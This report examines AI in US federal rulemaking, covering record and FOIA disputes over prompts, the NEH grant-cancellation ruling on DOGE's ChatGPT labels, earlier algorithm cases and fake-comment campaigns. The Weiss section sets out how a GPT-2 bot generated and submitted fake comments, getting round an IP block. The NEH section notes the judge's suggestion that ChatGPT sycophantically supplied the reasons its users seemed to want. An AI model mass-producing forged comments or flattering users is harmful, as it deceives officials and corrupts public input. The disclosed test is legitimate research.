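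**A summary that replaced the comments.** The third case, in which an official decides after reading a model's ten-page digest of the comments but none of the comments themselves, is much harder. The digest was before her and may have been all she considered, so it belongs in the "whole record" on the ordinary meaning of that phrase. But the D.C. Circuit held in *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Train* (1974) that the EPA could withhold staff summaries of a long hearing on the pesticide DDT, because the evidence was already public and the summaries would have shown which facts the administrator's aides thought important.

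That reasoning fits a model's digest poorly. Gemini made the selection, and a model does not write more cautiously because the public might read its work. The prompt has a better claim to protection because "find comments that support exempting local fleets" reveals what an official was considering. A court could sensibly include the digest in the record and let the agency argue for withholding the prompt. Courts have not yet decided this, and agencies have a strong reason to resist including the digest. If it leaves out the union's letter, it would help show that the official never learned of the letter.

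The authority of *Portland Cement* is itself uncertain. The APA's text requires only that a notice describe the terms of a proposal or the subjects involved, and in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court told lower courts not to add procedures that Congress had left out. Phillips and Moffa quote the separate opinion in the amateur-radio case by then-Judge Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, who objected that courts had expanded the APA's procedural requirements "well beyond what the text provides". If the Court adopted his view, agencies would have to disclose a model's assumptions only as far as needed to explain the final rule.

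### Will the prompts still exist?

A court cannot order an agency to produce a log that the agency has deleted. The Federal Records Act, which is separate from the record rule, governs what agencies must keep. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Government Executive (2026) dates to August 21, 2026, starts from the position that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. An output probably becomes a record if the agency saves it in its own systems and uses it for official business. A prompt probably becomes one if staff save it and circulate it or otherwise use it officially. Text that nobody downloads from the servers of ChatGPT or Claude may never count as something the agency "received".

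Even material that qualifies as a record may not be kept long. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later one exists. A model's draft of a preamble seems to fit that description, so an agency could perhaps delete it on the day the rule came out, before anyone had sued. A duty to preserve evidence can arise once a lawsuit is likely, but the Archives expressly left litigation out of its memo. The Archives does suggest there that an agency might save the prompts its staff use to search for documents, since it may have to describe the search to a judge, but it gives no such example for rulemaking.

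Other public bodies keep more records of their AI use. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) requires the owners of AI systems to retain every user interaction, including prompts, as official records. According to the California Special Districts Association's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026), cities have produced ChatGPT conversation logs in response to records requests. Full retention appears practical, at least for organisations that decide on it in advance.

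### Requests and lawsuits for the prompts

Advocacy groups have tried to get the material under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to agency documents unless an exemption applies. Agencies have 20 business days to respond. One exemption covers deliberative documents, so even a group that wins the right to a search may receive blacked-out pages.

The Education Department has faced the most suits about rulemaking. Student Defense (2025), a legal group for students, sued on 2 October 2025 over the department's alleged use of AI to review and answer public comments. On 4 June 2026 Student Defense (2026) sued twice more after the department failed to answer five requests, two about AI in rulemaking and three about the office that handles student borrowers' complaints.

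Democracy Forward has sought the prompts most directly. In a suit against the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the General Services Administration, HUD and OMB, it asked for all AI inputs and outputs related to regulatory comments or to repealing or rewriting rules. It also sued HUD and the State Department, partly over HUD's proposed repeals. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, asked the EPA in March 2026 for records on AI in chemical assessments, among other subjects, according to the National Law Review's *PEER Seeks Information on EPA's Use of AI* (2026).

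As of early December 2026, none of these suits appears to have led to a published ruling on whether an agency must release its prompts, but requests have still produced records. People outside the government know how SweetREX steered reviewers towards deletion only because HUD released the tool's guide. Other records obtained by Democracy Forward show that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to pick guidance documents for repeal, but not which tool it uses or how staff prompt it.

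Whether an agency must disclose a prompt may depend on the kind of prompt. A lawyer's one-off question to a chatbot looks deliberative, but DOGE's 8,000 words of standing instructions, which told a model how to judge every section of HUD's regulations, look more like a staff manual. FOIA requires agencies to publish staff manuals that affect the public.

### What agencies disclose now

Without a lawsuit, the public can consult agencies' yearly inventories of AI uses. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025 and rated 445 of them "high-impact". Some entries concern rulemaking. The Treasury Department listed a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents (*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*).

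However, a challenger needs to know whether a model wrote a particular rule, and an inventory only describes tools. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also has agencies report certain widely used commercial products in consolidated form. If a lawyer drafts a preamble in an ordinary chatbot, the inventory could therefore show only a general entry for office software.

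The EPA's disclosures show that it is hard to infer an agency's practice from its general statements. On its page for commenters, the EPA says it may use AI to identify substantive comments, sort their arguments by theme and summarise them, but that "responses to comments are drafted by humans". Yet its 2025 inventory, published in February 2026, includes a pilot in which its Region 8 office in Denver uses generative AI to summarise comments and prepare draft responses. According to the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), the agency did not rate the pilot high-impact because the output is not the "principal basis" for a decision.

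The two statements could both be true if the pilot covers only permits or other regional decisions, or if people rewrite every draft before it counts as a response. But a commenter on an EPA rule cannot tell whether either is the case, and the "principal basis" test lets an agency avoid the stricter category by stating that a person made the final decision. Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025) reported that groups opposing the repeal of the agency's climate finding had demanded a "detailed disclosure" for that rulemaking and called a failure to provide one a procedural violation.

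### Proposals for agency disclosure

Most reformers want agencies to disclose their use of AI in the rule's own documents. Aida would require them to disclose when they use AI for notice and comment, and perhaps which models and prompts they used. Jones and Ünel would have agencies explain the stages at which they used AI, the inputs and how they reviewed the output, and invite comment on the choice of model and vendor. For the tyre-pressure repeal, one paragraph might be enough to state which model grouped the comments, how many of its groupings staff checked by hand, and who wrote the answer to the union.

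Commenters can also ask the agency whether and how it used AI. When OPM proposed to make it easier to dismiss certain career officials, Ascher's organisation submitted eleven questions about the prompts, outputs, quality control and any outside people involved. He argues that agencies probably owe a reasoned reply to a comment that makes a legal case for disclosure. A request works best when it explains how the answer could change the rule, which would make it a significant comment. An agency can easily ignore a comment that only asks whether staff used ChatGPT, but it would have a harder time ignoring one that points out that its summary leaves out 200 letters about long-distance coaches and asks how the summary was made.

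Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, proposes a larger change with three parts. A "Model and System Dossier" would add documentation of each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions to the administrative record. A "material-model-change trigger" would require new procedure when an update to a system effectively amends the rule it applies. Under "deference to audit", courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to agency expertise.

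These ideas suit a system that keeps making decisions. If the FDA required extra tests for every drug that a model flagged, an updated model could flag different drugs without any change to the rule's text, and companies could fairly demand a chance to comment. These ideas suit AI drafting less well, because a published preamble stays the same when Google updates Gemini. A dossier would help with comment sorting, where Najera and colleagues found that the choice of model changes which arguments appear. But an audit measures a system's performance across many tasks, and a model with an excellent record will still write a one-sided rebuttal if an official orders one. Judges would need the prompt used for that rule as well as the dossier.

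Some of the information belongs to vendors. *FAR from the APA*, a post on Notice & Comment, points out that procurement law favours quick commercial purchases, often without thorough transparency audits, while the APA expects an agency to explain how it decided. SweetREX ran mainly on Gemini, so the government probably did not fully understand how Google had trained the model. Agencies could make access to such information a condition of purchase. The most useful terms would cover what a vendor can readily supply, such as test results, notice of updates, and logs the agency can export. Training data is harder to get and would rarely explain a particular answer. Existing terms can be unclear. FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security's contract with OpenAI made the agency responsible for record-keeping but did not make clear whether users' prompts were records.

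### Cost, candour and the penalty for honesty

A major rule may occupy a dozen people for two or three years. If each consults a model daily, they could produce many thousands of exchanges, which someone would have to collect and screen for privileged or personal material. Preambles are already long. Caputo cites a recent change to one number in an EPA air-quality standard, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and had a 200-page preamble. Challengers would search any new material for mistakes, including those that staff caught before publication. Caputo replies that an agency could reuse one audit of a system across many rules. That would reduce the work of preparing dossiers, but not the work of disclosing prompts.

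A stronger objection is that disclosure could discourage candour. One of the best uses of a model is to ask it for the weakest point in a draft, but an official who knew that the industry's lawyers would read the reply might not ask, and the rule would be worse. At a panel reported in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Dan Berkovitz, a former federal financial regulator, recalled that commissioners reach decisions by talking to staff and that those conversations don't usually enter the record. He wondered whether a commissioner's AI queries would have to. There is little reason to treat a commissioner's question to a model differently from the same question to an aide, so long as she still reads the evidence.

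Voluntary disclosure may also put agencies at a disadvantage. An admission could lead the suspicious judge whom Jones and Ünel describe to rule against the agency, and the former officials quoted by Lee warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI. An agency that keeps quiet runs little risk because, according to Aida, even heavy use could go completely unnoticed. Careful agencies would therefore attract more lawsuits than careless ones, and soon none would disclose their use of AI.

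A uniform duty to disclose AI use would remove most of that penalty, since a judge could infer little about any one agency from an admission they all make. The duty could also be narrow, requiring agencies to state in the preamble where AI supplied evidence, processed comments or drafted reasons, and to publish the prompts behind any figure the rule relies on. They would keep the remaining logs until the deadline for lawsuits had passed, so that a judge with grounds for suspicion could inspect them privately. Officials could still ask awkward questions in confidence, and most of the expense would arise only if somebody sued. Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, quotes Coglianese making a similar distinction, that the closer AI comes to major policy decisions, the more an agency needs transparency and public input.

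Congress would probably have to create a duty to disclose a model's role, or the White House could order it, because under *Vermont Yankee* the courts could not simply add it to the APA. The duty would also depend heavily on agencies' honesty, since an agency willing to sign a preamble nobody had read might also be willing to omit the disclosure.

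## What have courts decided about agencies that relied on AI?

The first known court ruling on a federal agency's reliance on a chatbot concerned grants, not rules. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon struck down the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives, had already awarded the grants when DOGE staff used ChatGPT to help choose which ones to cancel. McMahon held that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal power to make them. She did not decide whether they were arbitrary and capricious, the question that matters most for rules.

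### How DOGE used ChatGPT

Expert panels, staff and a council of private citizens normally review an application to the NEH before the chair decides. The NEH rarely cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, who has led the agency as acting chair, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in about two decades, and the examples he remembered involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and "gender ideology". NEH staff rated the connection of each grant made under President Biden to these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A". On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before.

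Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the NEH's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give an explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

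ChatGPT labelled all three of these projects as DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York, which dates from the Dutch colonial period | The work preserves and celebrates the architecture and culture of that period |
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes | The industry influenced city officials, followed by the tag "#DEI" |
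| An edition of all the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | The edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |

The prompt explains some of these results. "Relate at all" is a very low bar, and requiring a yes or no answer in one sentence left no room to note that a connection was trivial. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might also have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. Such sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT answered "No" for some projects.

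Fox pasted the answers word for word into the lists of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, did not know that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the projects whose "DEI rationale" showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from addresses outside the NEH. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

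One version of the notice told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and that the NEH was moving its funds in a new direction, but it did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

### How the lawsuit exposed the process

The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations sued in May 2025, and the Authors Guild followed with seven individual grantees. The government filed 27 documents as the administrative record, none of which showed who had selected the grants or how.

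In December 2025 McMahon ruled that these papers were not the "whole record" that the APA requires. She ordered the government to complete the record and allowed discovery into what the decision-makers had considered. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. The evidence now included a spreadsheet with Fox's prompt and ChatGPT's answers, so the plaintiffs could compare each label with the description it was based on.

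The plaintiffs questioned Fox and Cavanaugh under oath and learned what the two had not done, which the spreadsheet could not show. Asked whether they had reviewed the applications, Cavanaugh answered, "We did not." Fox agreed that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's idea of DEI would not discriminate by race. When lawyers showed McDonald some of ChatGPT's explanations, he said they did not identify any connection to DEI. According to the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs built their March 2026 motion for judgment on this testimony and the new records. They also posted videos of the depositions online. Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al* reported that the judge let them repost the videos because the witnesses were public officials acting in that role.

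Some evidence may have been lost because officials used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. The scholarly associations asked the court to penalise the government. McMahon criticised the practice but refused, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit. The most severe penalties for lost electronic evidence require proof of that intention, not just negligence. A challenger whose case depended on deleted prompts would therefore be in a much weaker position than these plaintiffs.

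The plaintiffs also benefited because the NEH's 27 documents didn't explain how anyone had chosen the grants, so McMahon could easily see that something was missing. A challenger to a rule would probably lack this advantage, since a rule comes with a preamble, which makes discovery much harder to get.

### What the court held

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds, as Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) correctly reported. She did not decide whether the cuts were arbitrary and capricious, although other accounts say she found that they were.

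| Claim | Result | How ChatGPT mattered |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE lacked statutory authority | Plaintiffs won | It was one of the methods DOGE used to make a choice that belonged to the NEH's chair |
| Free speech, under the First Amendment | Plaintiffs won | Its answers recorded the viewpoint that DOGE held against a project |
| Equal protection, under the Fifth Amendment | Plaintiffs won | Its answers often gave a project's focus on race, religion or sex as the reason for the label |
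| Arbitrary and capricious action, under the APA | Not decided | The court did not reach the question |

Congress gave the power to make grants to the NEH's chair, with the advice of the council. No statute gave DOGE power over the grants. The government argued that DOGE had only advised McDonald, but the emails and testimony showed that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions and that McDonald could not overrule them.

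The free-speech ruling rests on the purpose of the grants, which is to fund scholars' own work rather than government messages. Officials may not withdraw such a benefit because they dislike the views it supports. McMahon held that DOGE had done this to projects it associated with DEI, and had also penalised grantees for their perceived association with the Biden administration. She thought it made no difference that many of the labels were absurd, because it is unlawful to cancel a grant for a view an official dislikes, even if the official is wrong that the project expresses it.

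The equal-protection ruling concerned the criteria. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay", and ChatGPT's explanations reflected similar criteria. ChatGPT labelled a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI because the series would recognise their contributions. It answered "No" for a programme in which West Texas veterans would read war literature, explaining that the programme "focuses on veterans". Fox agreed with the DEI label on a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black people because the film was "focused on a singular race".

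McMahon ordered the government to rescind the notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds. She did not order it to pay. The NEH may still end a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant.

### Why the court did not decide the APA claim

The main obstacle was jurisdiction, meaning which court may hear the claim. People who say the government owes them money under a contract generally must sue in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that this rule may also apply to APA challenges to cancelled grants. The Authors Guild plaintiffs accepted that these orders appeared to block their APA claim, but preserved it for appeal. McMahon decided to wait for a full Supreme Court ruling, since the plaintiffs would get the same relief on the other grounds. She also noted that courts have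 not settled whether DOGE is an "agency" under the APA.

The confusion is understandable, because the plaintiffs did argue that the cuts were arbitrary and capricious. When McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025, she found that the APA claim would probably succeed, but only because the cuts probably violated the Constitution. She did so before anyone had told her about the use of ChatGPT. In her final opinion, she used the word "arbitrary" again, but as part of the test for equal protection.

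The plaintiffs would probably have won the claim if the judge had reached it. *State Farm* requires an agency to examine the relevant data, and nobody at DOGE had opened an application. Congress had also told the NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, but DOGE counted such work against a project. These faults would have been just as serious if Fox had written every label himself.

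The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, is now considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary by a legal advocacy group. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that the Council had already appealed the dismissal of part of its case in August 2025. The government argued throughout that the lawsuit belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. If the appeals court agreed, it could overturn the judgment without discussing ChatGPT.

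### "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT"

The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT by arguing that Fox had used it only to bring out context from the grant descriptions. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character who excused her behaviour by saying the devil had made her do it. She added that lawyers who file invented citations could equally say, "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT."

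She relied mostly on the facts of the case. DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. The government could not identify one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She concluded that when officials adopt AI-generated classifications as part of an official action, those classifications are "the Government's own".

The cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox had read every application and kept only the labels he agreed with, because he would still have been cancelling grants for their viewpoint. The judge treated the lack of review as evidence that DOGE had adopted the model's answers, but she did not hold that officials must review a model's output to a particular standard.

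### What the ruling means for rules

The ruling changes little for the text of a preamble. Under *Chenery*, courts already judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency published, so the agency that cited Hartwell and Osei in the tyre-pressure repeal would be responsible for the false study whether a person or a model wrote the citation. The ruling could matter more for work the public doesn't see. Suppose the agency told a model to set aside comments from "activists", and the model discarded every letter from a union. The agency could not defend itself by saying the software had made the selection.

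Ascher (2026), who supports the ruling, reads it in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* as establishing that language models are tools. He warns agencies against treating them as decision-makers and concludes that plans to outsource regulatory decisions to them "will not work". The judgment does not go that far. If an official with statutory authority had rubber-stamped a model's repeal of the tyre-pressure rule, using lawful criteria, none of the three grounds on which the plaintiffs won would have applied. A challenger would have to rely on the APA, which McMahon did not apply.

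The court attributed the model's labels to the government to stop it from escaping responsibility. Jones and Ünel could even use the ruling in an agency's favour. If a model's bad classifications become the government's own once officials adopt them, an agency might argue that a model's good reasons do too. But section 553 requires agencies to consider comments as well as give reasons, and an agency that used this argument to show it had considered them would be claiming credit for work nobody there had done.

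The part of the opinion about McDonald gives more support to Ascher and Lewis, who think that an official must engage with a model's output. His name was on the notices, but McMahon held that his signature "did not transform DOGE's decision into an NEH decision". She found it telling that he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others had not. An official who signed a preamble after 12 minutes might also be unable to explain it under questioning. Still, McDonald lost his authority to two people who overruled him, Fox and Cavanaugh. McMahon identified them as the real decision-makers and called ChatGPT their "chosen instrument". That description also makes it harder to argue, as Dooling does, that a model is an outsider that has been given an agency's power.

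Ascher points out that constitutional cases rarely produce evidence as explicit as the prompt here, which asked for a forbidden distinction, and the answers, which made it. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* describes a harder situation, in which a model weighs an improper factor without revealing it. Agencies often buy models trained on social media and other public text, which contains prejudices that no official could lawfully act on. The essay argues that an agency that relies on such a model's recommendation also relies on whatever improper factors shaped it. This concern is serious where the model makes the choice, as it did when labelling grants, but less so where staff test its recommendation against the record.

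Rulemaking normally gives people a chance to object beforehand, which the grantees did not have. They were told that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible. If DOGE had published its list and invited comments, the Albany foundation could have pointed out that a Dutch colonial house has nothing to do with DEI. An agency that repeals a rule under the good-cause exception skips public comment.

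### Earlier cases about algorithms

Courts ruled on automated decisions by public bodies years before ChatGPT. The best-known cases involved formulas and scoring systems, not language models, and the courts reached different conclusions about what had gone wrong.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should receive. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire, and many people lost hours of care. According to The Regulatory Review, the software reduced one amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems".

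Patients sued, and in 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The department's public notice of changes to its programme had not explained that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. In 2018 the trial judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted it under Arkansas's administrative procedure act, which, like the federal one, requires notice and a chance to comment.

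*Ledgerwood* is the most useful of these cases for rulemaking because the court treated the algorithm as the rule. The patients had to show only that the state had changed how it decided their care without telling the public. They did not have to prove that the formula was irrational or find out how it worked. A federal agency that let a model decide who qualified for a benefit could face the same objection, even if the model was very accurate. The case is less useful against an agency that uses a model only for drafting. If an agency publishes the text of the tyre-pressure repeal, the public can see what will change, and only that text is binding.

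Idaho used a formula to set individual budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that the formula rested on unreliable data and produced arbitrary results, and that the state had not given people a fair way to challenge their budgets. He held that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away something a person is entitled to.

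Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers by their students' test results, and could dismiss those who scored low. The company kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. He rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all, reasoning that the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify.

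The Houston case shows that the Constitution gives little protection against a poor method alone. Arbitrary-and-capricious review is more demanding because it requires an agency to connect its evidence to its choice. The Idaho and Houston cases also depended on individual rights to a budget or a job. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that people affected by a general rule have no due-process right to an individual hearing, so a coach operator or a drivers' union would struggle to use either case against an AI-drafted rule and would have to rely mainly on the APA.

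### Lawsuits over AI-drafted rules

No court appears to have ruled on whether a federal rule is unlawful because a language model drafted it. Ascher explained the NEH decision's consequences for regulators in July 2026 and cited no lawsuit over such a rule. Democracy Forward and Student Defense have filed suits concerning AI in rulemaking, but they are seeking records rather than asking a court to strike down a rule. A story circulating online that HUD has sued its own AI is satire.

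A challenger needs a published rule and some reason to think a model wrote it. No agency appears to have acknowledged publishing an AI-written rule, so the first case may begin with a suspicious mistake like the invented citations in *Hennepin County*. The ruling may also rest mainly on other faults, as it did in that case.

A judge could set aside the tyre-pressure repeal, for example, because the agency ignored the compromise the drivers' union proposed. The judge would then not have to decide whether a person at the agency had to do the reasoning, just as McMahon could rule for the grantees without deciding the APA claims.

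## What have fake-comment campaigns done so far?

For about a decade, campaigns have used software to file public comments in the names of people who did not write them or who do not exist. In the largest known case, from 2017, the programs could do little more than swap one stock phrase for another. Campaigns can now use language models, but nobody has proved that they did in the best-known recent cases.

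### 22 million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and apps and from charging companies more for faster delivery (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021). The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal through its own comment system. By comparison, Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted 19.77 million published comments up to November 2026 on all the rulemaking dockets at Regulations.gov, the comment site that some 200 other agencies share.

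In May 2021, after an investigation lasting several years, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the FCC's comments were fake. Her findings, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* set them out, divide the fakes as follows:

| Source | Fake comments | Position on repeal | Names on the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America | 8.5 million | For | Real people's, without their consent |
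| A 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against | Invented |

Broadband for America is a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast, according to Common Dreams (2021). It spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per fake comment, to hire six lead generators, which are companies that collect consumers' details for marketers. They were supposed to attract people with gift cards and sweepstakes and invite them to join the campaign, but nearly all the companies made up the responses instead. The same effort produced 500,000 fabricated letters to Congress, according to a statement from Free Press, a group that supports net neutrality (*New York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme*, 2021).

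James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so they may have thought they were buying real support. The student in California, working alone with automated software, submitted almost as many comments as the companies' $4.2 million campaign.

Only the suppliers have paid penalties. In 2021 three of them, Fluent, React2Media and Opt-Intelligence, agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices. In 2023 LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay another $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). LCX's share was $400,000, according to Good Jobs First's corporate-penalty database. Together the six owed about $5 million, a little more than Broadband for America had spent. But some of them also had income from similar work beyond net neutrality, having sent over a million comments and messages to other agencies and officials.

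Analysts could identify the campaigns from the wording of the comments long before anyone knew who had paid for them. In his 2017 analysis of the docket, Jeff Kao examined one campaign of 1.3 million comments. Weiss, in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, uses it to show how the method worked. A program fills a fixed sentence from lists of near-synonyms, so one comment opens with "I strongly", another with "I want to" and a third with "I'd like to". A sentence with eight slots and three choices for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, possible versions. Adding sentences multiplies the versions, but they all share one structure, which an analyst can find afterwards. Some fakes were easier to spot, such as the ten or more comments submitted under the name "Elvis Presley".

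The comments' wording was not enough to show who had submitted the fakes. Early analysts thought the duplicates came overwhelmingly from supporters of repeal, but James's office later attributed 9.3 million fakes, slightly more than half, to opponents of repeal, as The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* also reported. Repeated wording doesn't make a comment fake, since people often send form letters because they agree with them. Emprata, a research firm that Broadband for America paid to study the docket, classed 20.33 million comments as form letters.

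Fake comments probably did not decide the FCC's 3–2 vote for repeal in December 2017. Roughly equal numbers of them were filed on each side. If the commissioners had been following public opinion, the unique comments would have favoured voting against repeal, since Emprata counted 1.77 million against it and 24,000 in favour, as International Business Times' *Net Neutrality Debate* reported. James's investigators concluded that many of the fake comments had provided "cover" for a repeal, a political benefit that is hard to measure.

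### Weiss's bot and the Idaho Medicaid docket

Two years later Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate who had been studying how advocacy groups influence policy, tested whether better software could produce comments without a shared structure. He told the Harvard Gazette (2020) that he wanted agencies to understand what their open comment forms made possible.

Idaho had asked the federal government to let it add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The request was an application for a waiver, not a rule, but it had a federal comment period of its own on Medicaid.gov. Weiss went about the test in these steps:

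1. He downloaded 18,896 comments that people had sent about similar proposals in 17 states, and changed the names of places and governors to Idaho's.
2. He used them to train the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released that year.
3. The model wrote 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.
4. In October 2019 a program on an ordinary laptop opened the comment form, pasted in one comment, submitted it, waited for a random time and started again.
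5. When the comment period ended he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them. He had hidden a short tag in each so that officials could check.

The bot submitted 1,001 comments in just over four days, 55.3% of the 1,810 that the agency received. The site seems to have blocked his computer's IP address after 897 submissions. He sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt without further obstacles.

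He then paid people online to judge which comments came from a bot. To qualify, they had to sort at least five of six easy examples correctly. The 108 who passed each read 20 comments, drawn from 50 of the bot's and 50 others from the docket, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

The result has limits because Weiss discarded about half the comments he read, so his readers saw only the model's better work. The comments were also shorter than 500 characters, which left little room for mistakes, and the readers were not agency staff, who might notice an odd claim about a programme they know. Still, some of the bot's comments resembled arguments that had led courts to strike down similar requirements in other states. Others described invented experience, including 35 years as a social worker in Idaho. An official can check the legal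 arguments without knowing who sent them, but would need to know that the social worker exists before giving her account any weight.

### Detecting machine-made comments since then

The models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-2 and can write a thousand distinct, relevant comments without anyone weeding out the bad ones. Some readers have also become better at recognizing machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to sort 300 non-fiction articles into human-written and machine-written. The majority vote of five readers who often used language models for their own writing was wrong on only one article. They did far better than Weiss's readers, but an article gives a reader much more evidence than a three-sentence comment, and an agency with 100,000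 comments could not have five experts read each one.

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would solve only part of the problem, because it would flag a farmer who used ChatGPT to improve her English and miss a forger who wrote every comment without AI.

Recent floods of comments have often been much cruder than Weiss's. In May, ATF (2026), the federal firearms bureau, proposed that people filling in its forms should select their biological sex, a change that would affect transgender gun buyers. Until 20 July, 5.1% of the comments supported the proposal. Within 72 hours, 54% did. An Assigned Media investigation, republished in The Advocate as *Trump’s proposed anti-trans gun rule suddenly had thousands of new supporters*, found that 2,072 of the supportive comments, or 96%, followed one formula. Each had an opening such as "I applaud" or "I stand behind", one or two adjectives, a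 synonym for "policy" and sometimes a stock ending. Sixty lines of code using a decades-old text-matching technique identified nearly all of them.

Assigned Media could not prove fraud, since a campaign group might have given real supporters a tool that generated the wording, but the frequencies make that unlikely. Each opening phrase appeared 145 to 150 times, which implies about 14 openings. If 2,072 people had each received an opening at random, the totals would typically have differed from the average by about 12, so some openings would have appeared about 130 times and others about 165. Such even totals suggest that one program worked through a list in order. A campaign website could also have assigned the phrases in turn, but the totals would have stayed this even only if almost everyone who received a phrase submitted it unchanged.

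Many of the unusual names appeared mainly in online obituaries. Others matched living people, who had not yet replied to the reporters. Nobody has identified the sender, and ATF did not respond to questions.

A campaign that used a language model would have left no such formula to match. The cases reporters have exposed therefore probably over-represent careless campaigns, and nobody can use them to estimate how many better-disguised ones agencies have missed.

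### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

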